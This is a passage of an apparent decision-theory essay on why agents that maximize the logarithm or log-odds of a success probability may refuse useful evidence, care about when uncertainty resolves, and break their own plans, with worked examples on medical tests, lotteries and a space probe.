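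A related penalty occurs in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its observations probable under a model of what it wants. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) takes the quantity that agents minimize in the standard theory and extends it to future observations in what it argues is the most natural way. The extended quantity includes the expected information gain, a relative entropy between the agent's beliefs after and before an observation, so an agent that minimizes it pursues its goals while exploring as little as it can. Researchers normally use a version that rewards information gain, and the paper shows that this version equals the extended quantity minus the information gain. The penalty in the extended quantity applies to everything the agent learns about hidden states, while −KL(M, P₁) penalizes only what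 it learns about success.

### Tests that would settle the question

Suppose a perfect test could reveal now whether the patient will recover. There is a 90% chance that the test would lower the probability of recovery to zero, where ln p is minus infinity. No gain in the other 10% of cases can offset that, so the test's value under ln p is minus infinity. This would be true even if the patient were 99.9% likely to recover.

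The value is undefined under log-odds because the test sends the log-odds to plus infinity with probability 10% and to minus infinity with probability 90%, and an average of the two is undefined. Pomatto and his co-authors avoid the problem by assuming that no result rules out a hypothesis.

The arcsine function is finite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so its penalty for information is finite too. The perfect test changes the objective's expected value by 0.1 × π/2 − 0.32, or −0.16, which is equivalent to lowering the chance of recovery from 10% to 2.4%.

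Real tests are rarely perfect, but the penalty keeps growing as they improve. For the patient, a test that is right 99% of the time, whichever answer is true, carries a penalty of 3.6 under log-odds and 3.8 under ln p. At 99.9% accuracy, the penalties are 5.5 and 5.9. An engineer could keep the numbers finite by treating every chance below one in a thousand as one in a thousand. The penalty for a perfect test would then be 3.9 under ln p. With the limit at one in a million, it would be 10.1, so how much the agent would give up to avoid the information would depend on an arbitrary setting.

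An imperfect test can also have infinite value under log-odds. In *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond imagine an author waiting for a journal's decision who could ask either of two mentors what to expect. Paul gives a thumbs-up only when he is quite sure of acceptance, and Nell gives a thumbs-down only when she is quite sure of rejection. Economists call Paul's advice *positively skewed* and Nell's *negatively skewed*.

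In an extreme version, Paul praises half of the papers that the journal will accept and none of the others, while Nell condemns half of the papers that it will reject and none of the others. A paper that Paul praises is certain to be accepted, so KL(P₁, P₀) is infinite for his advice, while KL(P₀, P₁) is only ln 2. An author who maximized log-odds would value Paul's advice at infinity, even with a 1% chance of acceptance, and Nell's at minus infinity, even with a 99% chance. The rule that pessimists avoid information and optimists seek it therefore holds only for tests with balanced errors, or for tests too weak to move p across 50%.

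Less skewed advice has smaller effects. Suppose Paul praises 30% of the papers that the journal will accept and 10% of those it will reject, while Nell criticizes 10% of the papers it will accept and 30% of those it will reject. At an even chance of acceptance, Paul's advice is worth +0.019 in log-odds and Nell's −0.019. The author would consult this version of Paul at any chance above 43%. An author who maximized ln p would consult neither of them, but Paul's advice would lower that objective less than Nell's. Masatlioglu and his co-authors prove that, between tests with the same variance and opposite skew, positive skew is preferable whenever the slope of the function is convex, as it is for ln p, the log-odds and the arcsine function. The slope of p² is a straight line, so an agent that maximizes p² is indifferent to skew.

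Economists who study persuasion use a graphical method to find out whether any test would suit a given agent. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) credits it to a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. The method is to draw the *concave envelope* of g, the lowest concave curve that never falls below g. The envelope's height at p is the highest average of g that any test could produce, and a test with two results can achieve it.

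The logarithm is its own envelope, so a test that leaves the agent's actions unchanged can't help an agent that maximizes ln p. The envelope of p² is the straight line from 0 to 1, which the agent reaches by learning for certain whether it will succeed. For the arcsine function, the envelope follows the curve up to p = 15.5% and then a straight line to certainty. Below 15.5%, the agent refuses every test that wouldn't change its actions. Above 15.5%, the ideal test would either prove success or lower the chance of success to 15.5%.

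### Evidence that improves the decision

Useful evidence raises the average chance of success but also makes that chance vary more, and the gain may or may not outweigh the penalty for the added variation. Suppose a dangerous infection has three strains. A quarter of patients have strain A, a quarter strain B, and half strain C.

| | Strain A (25%) | Strain B (25%) | Strain C (50%) | All patients |
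|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cured by drug A | 15% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| Cured by drug B | 3% | 15% | 1% | 5% |

A doctor who does not know the strain can give a patient a 5% chance of recovery with either drug. A free laboratory test identifies the strain. If it is A or B, the doctor prescribes the matching drug and the chance rises to 15%. If it is C, the chance falls to 1% whatever the doctor does. The two cases are equally likely, so the average chance is 8%, and the test saves thirty lives per thousand patients.

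A doctor who maximizes the average of ln p will refuse this test, because the average is −3.00 without it and −3.25 with it. A doctor who maximizes the average log-odds will also refuse it, because that average is −2.94 without the test and −3.16 with it. The test is as bad as lowering every patient's chance to 3.9% under ln p, or to 4.1% under log-odds.

With less extreme functions, the agent takes the test. The arcsine objective values the test as if it raised the chance of success to 6.1%, and 1 − (1 − p)^10 values it as if it raised the chance to 5.8%. Both undervalue the test, but concavity alone is not enough to make an agent refuse useful evidence. The objective p² overvalues the test, as if it raised the chance to 10.6%.

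The example needs two curable strains. If there were only one, and half of all patients had it, the doctor could give everyone the drug for that strain and already cure at least 7.5% of them.

For ln p, the value of useful evidence splits neatly into a gain and a charge:

ln(p̄/p₀) − KL(M, P₁),

where p̄ is the average success chance with the evidence and P₁ is now the distribution of results among the cases that end in success. The laboratory test raises the average chance from 5% to 8%, a gain of 0.47. However, 15 out of every 16 patients who recover have strain A or B, compared with half of all patients, and that difference costs 0.73. A test with this charge would have to slightly more than double the average chance of recovery before the doctor accepted it.

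Whether the test breaks even depends mostly on the chance of success after a bad result. Suppose that identifying the strain also let the doctor adjust the dose, so that treatment worked better after the test while the chance without the test stayed at 5%. If strain C still left a 1% chance, the chance with strains A and B would have to rise from 15% to 25% for a doctor who maximizes ln p to break even, and to 21.5% for one who maximizes log-odds. If the chance with strains A and B stayed at 15%, the chance with strain C would have to rise from 1% to 1.7% under ln p, or to 1.5% under log-odds. Under ln p, adding two-thirds of a percentage point to the chance with strain C therefore raises the objective as much as adding ten percentage points to the chance with strains A and B.

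With the cure rates in the table, suppose the laboratory reports only "use drug A" or "use drug B", picking one at random when the strain is C. Patients are just as well off, because the drugs are equally poor against strain C. After either report, half of the patients have the strain that the recommended drug targets, so the chance of recovery is 8%. Since both reports raise the chance of recovery, the expected value of g(p) rises for every strictly increasing g. For ln p, the increase is the full 0.47.

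A doctor who maximizes ln p would therefore ask the laboratory not to identify strain C. The shorter report is a garbled version of the full one, and by Blackwell's theorem no expected-utility maximizer strictly prefers it. The doctor wants to know which drug to use and objects only to learning how bad the prospects are.

Whether evidence is useful also depends on the available actions. Whitmeyer describes a doctor who cannot tell a sprained hand from a broken one and can either put it in a cast or do nothing. If the two injuries are equally likely, any information helps. An insurer might then also cover stretching exercises, which are better than doing nothing for a broken hand but worse for a sprained one. Weak evidence no longer changes what the doctor does, because the exercises remain the best choice. That evidence is now worthless, but harmless, to a doctor who maximizes expected utility.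 A doctor who maximizes ln p would have welcomed it before the exercises were covered but would now avoid it, unless the exercises worked equally well for both injuries.

### Preferences over one's own beliefs

Economists have built models in which people value information by this same procedure. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended expected utility to feelings, such as anxiety, that people have before they know how things will turn out. In such models, a person's utility depends partly on what they believe, and they value a test by the average utility of the beliefs it might lead to. Eliaz and Spiegler show that the function from beliefs to utility can also account for later actions if it assigns each belief the utility of the best action given that belief, which is the second step of the procedure.

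These models address real behaviour. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a 1998 study in which 46% of people whose blood had been tested for genetic mutations linked to breast cancer risk declined to learn the results. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008), in *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information*, analyse how accurate a test such a person would choose, given that a more accurate test improves decisions but may hurt more. Their trade-off has the same form as the gain of 0.47 and the charge of 0.73. But an anxious patient who refuses a result avoids actual suffering, which the charge in their model represents. When an agent's goal is only that the patient recovers, nothing in the goal corresponds to the charge.

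The link between convexity and a liking for news is robust. Grant, Kajii and Polak, in *Intrinsic Preference for Information*, recover a version of it without assuming expected utility. In the model of Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2020), *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, people get utility in every period from the prospects they currently hold, and someone who always prefers some news to none must have a convex utility for those prospects. A separate line of work, which Peter Wakker began in 1988, traces a dislike of information to violations of independence.

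Gul and his co-authors also explain the "ostrich effect", the tendency of investors to check their retirement accounts more often after the market has risen than after it has fallen, even if they never change their investments. They propose that people put extra weight on the best and worst prospects they have held so far, which makes news less attractive when it might set a new low. An agent that maximizes log-odds also seeks information more readily when things are going well, but its history doesn't matter. If its chance of success fell from 90% to 60%, it would still want a test with balanced errors.

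Masatlioglu and his co-authors measured such preferences directly. In their first experiment, 700 people each had an even chance of winning $10. The experimenters had already rolled the die that decided the outcome, but would not reveal it until the end of the session, about half an hour later. Meanwhile, each person chose between two sources of clues, neither of which could affect the prize. Across this and four other studies, between 11% and 30% of people avoided the most informative source, and between 67% and 81% preferred positively skewed information to negatively skewed information. In one of the studies, which offered genetic tests for the risk of Alzheimer's disease, 19% of the people who refused the most informative test would take a positively skewed one and only 4% a negatively skewed one. Agents that maximize ln p or log-odds also prefer positive skew.

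Eliaz and Spiegler doubt that belief-based utility can explain everything it seems to. They describe a patient who wants accurate tests when fairly sure of being healthy and avoids them when fairly sure of being ill. They prove that no continuous function of beliefs produces this pattern for every possible test, even though a function that is concave below 1/2 and convex above it seems to fit.

The proof first subtracts a straight line from the function so that it equals zero at both ends. This doesn't change which test a patient prefers, and it means that complete information scores zero whatever the patient believes beforehand. If a patient who is nearly sure of being healthy prefers complete information to every other test, the function cannot be above zero anywhere, because for any intermediate belief, some test leads either to that belief or to certainty. Complete information is then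 also the best choice for a patient who is nearly sure of being ill.

The arcsine function avoids the contradiction because an agent that maximizes it does not always prefer more accurate tests, even when it is confident. At a 90% chance of success, the agent scores no information at 1.25, complete information at 1.41, and a less accurate test that would either prove success or lower the chance to 15.5% at 1.43.

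## Testing whether the order in which uncertainty resolves matters

An agent that averages g over what it might learn cares when news arrives, so the timing can determine which of two plans it chooses, even if nobody will act on the news. The commenter who called Yudkowsky's objective incoherent gave an example with two options. The first is a 50/50 lottery that leaves humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, and the second is a flat 0.5% chance.

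### One lottery with two values

Multiplying out the probabilities gives the lottery a 0.55% chance of survival, compared with 0.5% for the flat option. Over 100,000 repetitions, the lottery would succeed 550 times on average and the flat option 500 times. The log-odds are −5.20 for the lottery and −5.29 for the flat option, so an agent that multiplies first and then takes the log-odds chooses the lottery.

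Suppose the agent works out the log-odds it would have after the draw. They would be −6.91 or −4.60, which average −5.75, the log-odds of a 0.32% chance. The agent now chooses the flat option. It would even accept a flat 0.33% in place of the lottery, giving up two-fifths of its chance of success.

The commenter's arithmetic is right, but the comment wrongly attributes the drop to the logarithm being convex. The logarithm is concave, and so are the log-odds below 50%. A convex function would have made the lottery look better after the draw.

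The order of events can matter even more than this example suggests. Suppose a coin and a thousand-sided die decide the lottery. If the coin lands tails, humanity survives only if the die shows 1. If it lands heads, humanity survives if the die shows any number from 1 to 10. Tossing the coin first leaves a 0.1% or 1% chance of survival, as in the comment. If the die is rolled first, a 1 guarantees survival, a roll from 2 to 10 leaves a 50% chance, and any other roll is fatal. The table shows the flat chance of survival that an agent would consider as good as the lottery if it averaged its objective after only the coin or only the die had landed.

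| Objective | Coin and die together | After the coin | After the die |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| ln p | 0.55% | 0.32% | 0 |
| Log-odds | 0.55% | 0.32% | Undefined |
| Arcsine of √p | 0.55% | 0.43% | 0.0075% |
| p² | 0.55% | 0.71% | 5.7% |

The coin, the die and humanity's prospects are the same in every column. Yet an agent that maximizes ln p or the arcsine function would choose the lottery over the flat 0.5% if the coin and die landed together, but refuse it if the coin landed first. An agent that maximizes p² would choose the lottery in every case, but would value it far more if the die landed first.

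### Multiplying out or evaluating in stages

An agent can avoid this by accepting reduction, in which case it maximizes p. The commenter accepted this use of log-odds for policies that the agent chooses now and judges by its present probabilities. Alternatively, the agent can value each position it might be in after the first stage and then combine those values.

A careful choice of g cannot make the two methods agree. If they agreed on every lottery that leads to chance p with probability λ and to chance q otherwise, then

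g(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λg(p) + (1 − λ)g(q)

would hold for all p, q and λ. Only a straight line satisfies this.

Whether an agent that evaluates in stages is incoherent depends on what counts as an outcome. If the only outcomes are survival and extinction, the coin-first lottery between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival is the same gamble as a flat 0.55% chance, and an agent that prefers one to the other violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. But the outcome might instead be the chance of survival that humanity has on a certain date. The two chances are then different prizes, like two sums of money, and averaging their log-odds is ordinary expected utility. The preference is then coherent, at least while no possible chance is exactly 0 or 1, but it is about chances held on a date, and somebody who wants humanity to survive has no obvious reason to adopt it.

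David Kreps and Evan Porteus formalized preferences of this kind in 1978. Their agents can satisfy independence at every stage and still prefer early or late resolution, because they do not treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall probabilities. For a goal that is either met or not, their approach gives the *averaging rule*, which takes the expected value of g over the chances of success that the first stage might produce. The penalties for information calculated earlier all used this rule.

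### Applying the same rule twice

Uzi Segal proposed another way to evaluate lotteries in stages. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) explains it through two assumptions. *Time neutrality* means that the agent does not care when uncertainty resolves, as long as it all resolves at once. *Recursivity* means that an agent that prefers one single-stage lottery to another also prefers the first as a branch of any larger lottery. An agent that meets both assumptions follows the *folding-back rule*. It replaces each second-stage lottery with the sure prize it considers equally good, then values the first stage by the same method, treating those sure prizes as the outcomes.

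Take an even lottery between a 25% and a 75% chance of success, and let the agent weight probabilities by r(p) = p², with success worth 1 and failure 0. The 25% chance is worth 0.0625 to this agent and the 75% chance is worth 0.5625. The first stage is therefore a coin flip between those two values, and the rank-dependent formula gives the possible gain a weight of r(1/2), or 0.25:

0.0625 + 0.25 × (0.5625 − 0.0625) = 0.1875.

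If all the uncertainty resolved at once, the agent would have a 50% chance of success, worth 0.25. The averaging rule with g(p) = p² gives different values.

| When the uncertainty resolves | Averaging rule | Folding-back rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Partly at the start | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| All at the start | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An agent that averages p² wants as much news as possible, as early as possible. An agent that folds back with the same function is indifferent between learning everything now and learning everything later, but dislikes learning in stages. If the first stage leads to a chance of success b with probability q and to a lower chance a otherwise, this news raises the value by q(1 − q)(b − a)² under averaging and lowers it by 2aq(1 − q)(b − a) under folding back. Both formulas give 0.0625 in this example.

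Describing an agent as one that "maximizes p²" therefore does not settle how it values information, because the rule for applying p² matters as much as the function itself. An agent that averages p² values the earlier blood test, which changes nobody's treatment, as if it raised the chance of recovery from 10% to 15.9%. An agent that folds back with p² values the same test as if it lowered the chance from 10% to 8.4%, and would refuse it.

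A weighting function r has to run from 0 at impossibility to 1 at certainty, but ln p and log-odds both fall to minus infinity as p approaches 0. An agent that maximizes either of them in stages therefore has to use the averaging rule or rescale the function first.

Folding back also requires a sure outcome that the agent values as much as the gamble it replaces. A gambler can name a sure sum of money that is as good as a 25% chance of $100, but a patient who will either live or die has no sure outcome between the two. The calculation above treats 0.0625 as if it were such an outcome, which makes sense only if partial success is possible or the agent has some other scale on which to place it.

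### When an agent always prefers a single resolution

Dillenberger found that folding-back agents always prefer a lottery to resolve in one stage exactly when their single-stage choices obey a condition he calls *negative certainty independence*. If such an agent prefers some lottery to a sure prize, it doesn't reverse that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery. Certainty can make the sure prize more appealing, and mixing removes that extra appeal.

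The condition weakens independence just enough to permit a common pattern of choice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. In the first choice, 80% took the sure prize, but in the second, 65% took the chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so an expected-utility maximizer would choose the same prize both times. Dillenberger's condition allows people to switch from 3,000 to 4,000, but not from 4,000 to 3,000. When John Conlisk repeated two of Allais's questions with 236 people, 119 violated expected utility, and only 16 of those did so in the direction the condition rules out.

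Faruk Gul's theory of *disappointment aversion* shows why this pattern goes with a dislike of gradual news. In it, outcomes better than the gamble's overall value get less weight, and a number β sets how much less. When β = 1 and the agent values money linearly, a chance p of winning a prize is worth p/(2 − p) times the prize. An 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth 2,667, so the agent prefers the sure 3,000. In the second choice, a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 444 and a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 429, so the agent prefers the chance of 4,000.

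Suppose the 20% chance comes in two steps. The agent has a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where it has an 80% chance of winning 4,000. Folding back, the agent replaces the second round with a sure 2,667, which it values equally. But it values a 25% chance of 2,667 at only 381, compared with 444 if everything resolves at once. The replacement lowers the value because 2,667 is equivalent to the second round only when the agent is certain to receive it.

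Dillenberger's proof repeats this step. It starts from the folded-back lottery, whose outcomes are all sure sums, and swaps each sum for the lottery it replaced. Under the condition, no swap can make the agent worse off, and the last swap produces the original gamble resolved in a single stage. Conversely, if an agent violates the condition for some lottery, sure prize and mixture, it would prefer some two-stage gamble built from them to resolve gradually.

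Dillenberger proves that the only rank-dependent agents that never prefer to learn in stages are expected-utility maximizers, which are indifferent. He gives an example of an agent that does prefer stages, with r(p) = p² and prizes of 0, 1 and 2. A coin flip leads either to a sure 1 or to a gamble with a 70.7% chance of 2 and otherwise nothing. The square of 0.707 is 0.5, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Both branches are worth 1, so the lottery is worth 1 when it resolves in stages. If everything resolves at once, the agent faces a 14.6% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 1 and a 35.4% chance of 2, which it values at only 0.85.

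The next table applies the folding-back rule to this lottery and to three others in which success is worth 1 and failure 0.

| Lottery | p² in stages | p² at once | Gul in stages | Gul at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hurdles, each with a 50% chance, both needed | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.111 | 0.143 |
| Two attempts, each with a 50% chance, one needed | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| Even odds of a 25% or 75% chance | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.295 | 0.333 |
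| Dillenberger's three prizes | 1 | 0.854 | 1.031 | 1.037 |

The agent that maximizes Gul's function with β = 1 prefers a single resolution in every row. The agent with r(p) = p² is indifferent between a single resolution and learning the result of each hurdle in turn, but it prefers a single resolution to learning the result of each attempt. It never gains from gradual news when success and failure are the only outcomes, but it prefers gradual news in the last row, where there is a third prize. Someone who chose p² to make an agent cautious, and tested it only on goals that are either met or not met, would not discover this preference.

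Gul's agents prefer a single resolution whenever β is zero or more, and gradual resolution whenever β is between −1 and 0. Few other familiar theories give such a simple rule. Dillenberger shows that quadratic utility, another well-known alternative to expected utility, satisfies his condition only where it coincides with expected utility. The same is true of a broad class of theories that includes Gul's, if preferences must vary smoothly. Gul's theory can satisfy the condition without reducing to expected utility because it has a kink at the gamble's own value, where outcomes change from disappointing to pleasing.

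### News in many small steps

The loss from gradual resolution can become very large. Suppose a goal is met if most of an odd number of fair coin tosses land heads, so that the chance of success is 50% however many tosses there are. An agent that folds back with r(p) = p² gives the better branch of every toss a weight of 0.25 and the worse branch 0.75. It therefore values the whole process at the probability of getting a majority of heads from a coin that lands heads only a quarter of the time.

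| Number of tosses watched | Value | As good as this chance, resolved at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.156 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.104 | 32% |
| 11 | 0.034 | 19% |
| 21 | 0.006 | 8% |

An agent that had to watch 21 tosses would thus trade a 50% chance of success for a 9% chance that resolved all at once. Dillenberger proves more generally that if an agent gives the better of two outcomes less weight than its probability, any lottery can be split into enough stages to bring its value arbitrarily close to that of its worst prize. The *gradual resolution premium* is his term for the amount an agent would pay to avoid the stages.

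Under the averaging rule, the number of steps does not matter, because the value depends only on what the agent knows on the date when it reads off its success chance. Two reports that leave it with the same knowledge on that date have the same value whether they arrive together or a month apart. An agent that averages ln p would be just as averse to learning ten test results together as one at a time.

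The two rules also differ over useful information. Under folding back, an agent always ranks perfect information above every other kind exactly when it always prefers uncertainty to resolve in a single stage. Dillenberger's proof separates two benefits of perfect information, which lets the agent take the best action in every case and leaves no uncertainty for a later stage. Partial information also improves decisions, but the agent may dislike the uncertainty that remains.

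For example, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success without a test. With the test, its chance becomes either 40% or 62%, with equal probability, if it takes the best action for each result. The average is 51%, so the test is slightly useful. An agent that folds back with p² values having the test like a 46.5% chance of success, so it refuses the test. The same agent would accept the laboratory test for the three strains of infection, which raises the chance of recovery from 5% to 8%, although it would value that test as if it raised the chance only to 7.5%. It would also never choose no information over free perfect information, because Edward Schlee showed in 1990 that no rank-dependent agent does.

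### How people react to gradual news

People often behave as if learning the outcome of a risk in stages made the risk worse. Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters found in 1997 that students invested less in risky assets when they evaluated the outcomes more often. Michael Haigh and John List repeated the experiment with professional traders in 2005 and found a stronger effect. In both experiments, however, people who saw results more often could also change their investment more often, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of frequent news.

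In a 2005 experiment by Bellemare, Krause, Kröger and Zhang, all subjects had to commit in advance to investing the same amount in each of three periods. One group knew they would hear the result after every draw, and the other knew they would hear only the final total. The first group invested significantly less on average. Neither group could act on what they heard, so the difference in investment came only from how often they expected to hear results.

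This does not show that the subjects were folding back, because another explanation, *myopic loss aversion*, also predicts that frequent reports discourage investment. In that explanation, people feel losses more keenly than gains and judge each result separately, so someone who looks after every draw sees more losses. As Dillenberger points out, a folding-back agent cares about final wealth, whereas myopic loss aversion depends on how each separate gamble turns out.

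Yoram Halevy's 2007 experiment came closer to testing Segal's rule. He asked people to price four two-stage gambles, some of which resolved in a single stage and one of which resolved gradually. About 60% of the subjects gave answers consistent with Segal's assumptions, and about 40% fitted a version of the rule without expected utility. This second group gave roughly the same price to a gamble that resolved entirely in the first stage and one that resolved entirely in the second, and a lower price to the gradual one. Their prices match the pattern in the folding-back column for the 25% and 75% chances, but most of Halevy's subjects did not follow that pattern.

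People can dislike receiving news in instalments and still want it early. In experiments by Masatlioglu and his colleagues, at most 30% of people avoided the most informative source available. Time neutrality cannot explain why someone would want complete news about a prize half an hour early, since a time-neutral agent would be equally happy to wait. Dillenberger gives the example of an anxious student who wants to know an exam grade as soon as possible but would rather wait for it than hear the mark for each question separately. Kreps and Porteus's theory describes the student's impatience, and Segal's describes the wish to hear everything at once. Grant, Kajii and Polak connected preferences about timing with liking news for its own sake.

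Dillenberger suggests that gradual resolution may help explain why people buy expensive insurance for small things. He quotes a newspaper column about a retailer that insured a $90 phone for $1.70 a week, or nearly $90 a year, when a fair price was probably closer to $9. The owner of an uninsured phone faces the risk again every week, and an agent that folds back over fifty-two weeks may pay a lot to avoid that risk. This is a conjecture, since Dillenberger leaves the formal analysis for later work.

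### Which uncertainty counts as already resolved

The commenter on Yudkowsky's post also asked whether to treat different kinds of uncertainty differently. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as a distant digit of π that nobody has calculated. Physical chance is a feature of events, such as the decay of an atom in the next hour. *Indexical uncertainty* is uncertainty about one's place in the world, such as which of two identical rooms one has woken up in.

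An agent that maximizes p can ignore these distinctions once it has assigned its probabilities. If it gives even odds to a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival, the total is 0.55%, whatever the even odds are about. An agent that averages log-odds has to decide which uncertainty belongs inside p and which to average over afterwards. Suppose the even odds concern one of three things: a coin that will be tossed tomorrow, a coin tossed yesterday but still covered, or the parity of a digit of π that nobody will calculate for decades. Both coins will be visible within a year, and whatever decides survival after that is physical chance. The table gives the flat chance that the agent would consider equally good under three readings of "the chance of survival".

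| Source of the even odds | The agent's own probability today | The physical chance today | The probability that people will hold in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's coin | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.32% |
| Yesterday's covered coin | 0.55% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| The digit of π | 0.55% | 0.32% | 0.55% |

If p means the physical chance of success, the digit of π has already fixed it at either 0.1% or 1%, and the agent doesn't know which. The covered coin has also fixed p already, but tomorrow's coin hasn't. If p means the probability of success that people will assign a year from now, both coins count as resolved and the digit doesn't. When the alternative is a flat 0.5%, each 0.55% in the table favors choosing the lottery and each 0.32% favors refusing it.

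"Present information" is ambiguous when the uncertainty is logical, so the instruction to use one's own present probability doesn't settle the matter, though it seems to because it puts 0.55% in every row. The digit follows from the definition of π, which the agent knows, so a perfect reasoner with the same information would already know it. An agent that asks what log-odds its information supports will therefore treat the digit as resolved and average over its possible values, while an agent that uses the probability it can work out will not.

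The physical reading has a more drastic problem if the world is deterministic, because the physical chance of survival is then already 0 or 1, and its log-odds are negative or positive infinity. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the world. If a quantum coin determines whether the chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%, then 0.55% of the branches survive, counting each by its weight. If the digit of π determines it, either 0.1% or 1% of them survive. Someone who cared about the log-odds of the surviving share would therefore prefer the quantum coin to the digit, although both give any particular observer the same chance of survival.

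Economists have studied a related distinction between risks with known probabilities and *ambiguous* risks, whose probabilities are unclear. Evren (2017), in *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse*, describes how Segal modeled ambiguity in 1987 using two-stage lotteries. The agent gives a weight to each value that an unclear probability might have, and treats discovering the true value as a first stage that comes before the gamble itself, even if no one will ever reveal that value.

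Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls out of 100, and another holds either 25 or 75, with equal probability. A bet on red has a 50% chance of winning with either urn. An agent that folds back with p² values the bet at 0.25 with the known urn and 0.1875 with the unknown one. It also prefers the known urn if it bets on black. Most people share this preference, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. In Segal's theory, an agent can have this preference only if it rejects reduction, and it rejects reduction only if it violates independence in ordinary gambles.

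Evren proves that an agent in Segal's theory avoids ambiguity whatever its beliefs about the unknown probabilities only if it satisfies Dillenberger's condition. He also finds that any departure from independence will produce either Ellsberg's pattern or its reverse for some beliefs. The evidence for a common cause is mixed. He cites a 2015 study by Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva that found a significant correlation among avoiding ambiguity, avoiding two-stage gambles and making choices like those in Allais's examples. Another 2015 study, by Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, found only a weak association between attitudes to ambiguity and attitudes to two-stage gambles.

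Suppose an agent averages log-odds over unknown probabilities and wins if it draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. It is indifferent between an urn with 50 red balls and one equally likely to hold 25 or 75, because the log-odds of 25% and 75% cancel out. It prefers an urn with 5 red balls to one equally likely to hold 1 or 9, which it treats as holding 3.1. But it prefers an urn equally likely to hold 91 or 99, which it treats as holding 96.9, to one with 95. People tend to have the opposite preferences. According to Evren, some experiments suggest that people would rather not know the exact probabilities when a gain looks unlikely, and David Dillenberger and Uzi Segal have modelled people who dislike ambiguity only when a gain is moderately or very likely.

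The same difficulty can arise between two colleagues who agree about every probability. Suppose a research plan has a 0.1% or 1% chance of success, depending on whether a certain algorithm exists, and both colleagues think there is a 50% chance that it does. One regards the algorithm's existence as a mathematical fact, averages the log-odds over it and values the plan at 0.32%. The other regards it as one more thing that might go wrong, includes it in p and values the plan at 0.55%. They will disagree about whether to fund a rival plan with a 0.5% chance, solely because they treat the uncertainty about the algorithm differently.

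## Testing whether the agent will keep to its own plan

Like the two colleagues, an agent can take different views of which uncertainty is settled, because a coin toss that is still to come on Monday may have happened by Wednesday. The agent may then prefer a plan at the start and later prefer to depart from it, even if nothing has surprised it. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*.

A decision tree, which branches wherever the agent chooses and wherever chance decides something, shows whether this will happen. The test has three steps:

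1. List the complete plans, which cover every choice the agent might face, and find the one with the highest value at the start.
2. Move to each later point where the agent has a choice. Treat everything that has happened by then as settled, and work out the objective again for the options that remain.
3. If the best option at any of these points differs from the one in the plan, the agent will not keep to its plan.

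The second step assumes that the agent ignores the branches it did not reach. Hill (2020) calls this assumption consequentialism in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*. Hill also argues that the tree should contain the information the agent itself expects to receive. An investor who expects a drug company to publish either its full trial results or nothing has no reason to plan for a partial announcement.

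An agent that maximizes p always passes this test. Its overall chance of success is a weighted average of its chances at the later points, so raising the chance at one of them also raises the average. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists dynamic consistency, which this test checks, among the conditions of Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts.

### A repair that the plan rules out

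Suppose a space probe's antenna is equally likely to have opened or jammed. The mission has an 80% chance of success if the antenna opened and a 2% chance if it jammed. A repair routine that costs $300,000 would raise the 2% to 4% but would not help if the antenna opened. The mission's director maximizes the logarithm of the overall chance of success, minus the expected cost in millions of dollars. Before deciding on the repair, the director can look at free data that show whether the antenna jammed.

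| When the director evaluates the plans | Repair if jammed | Never repair |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | ln 0.42 − 0.15 = −1.02 | ln 0.41 = −0.89 |
| After learning that the antenna jammed | ln 0.04 − 0.30 = −3.52 | ln 0.02 = −3.91 |

At the start, the better plan is never to repair the antenna. But if the antenna has jammed, the repair adds 0.69 to the logarithm of the chance of success and carries a penalty of only 0.30, so the director orders it. The probability of a jam was one half, so the director did not change plans because something unlikely happened.

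The reversal occurs because the logarithm is steeper when the chance of success is low. At the start, the repair would raise the overall chance from 41% to 42%, which adds 0.024 to the logarithm, and the director would pay for it half the time. The best plan therefore includes the repair only if it costs less than about $48,000. Once the antenna has jammed, the same repair doubles the chance of success, and the director will pay up to $693,000. At any price in between, the director plans not to make the repair but does so once the antenna jams. With log-odds in place of the logarithm, this range runs from about $82,000 to $714,000. A director who valued success at a fixed sum would pay up to 2% of that sum at both times.

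*Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) draws on work by the economist Robert Strotz to describe how agents with such objectives might behave. A *naive* agent makes a new plan at each point as if it would never revise that plan. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will carry out.

A naive director plans not to repair whatever the data show, and so sees no harm in looking at them. A sophisticated director knows that looking will lead to a repair if the antenna has jammed, so looking is worth −1.02. Without the data, not repairing is worth −0.89, and repairing whatever the antenna's condition is worth −1.17. The sophisticated director therefore declines the free look and would pay up to $126,000 to avoid it.

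The naive director gives the mission a 42% chance of success, compared with 41% under the sophisticated one, at an average cost of $150,000. The repair is worth its price if success is worth more than $15 million.

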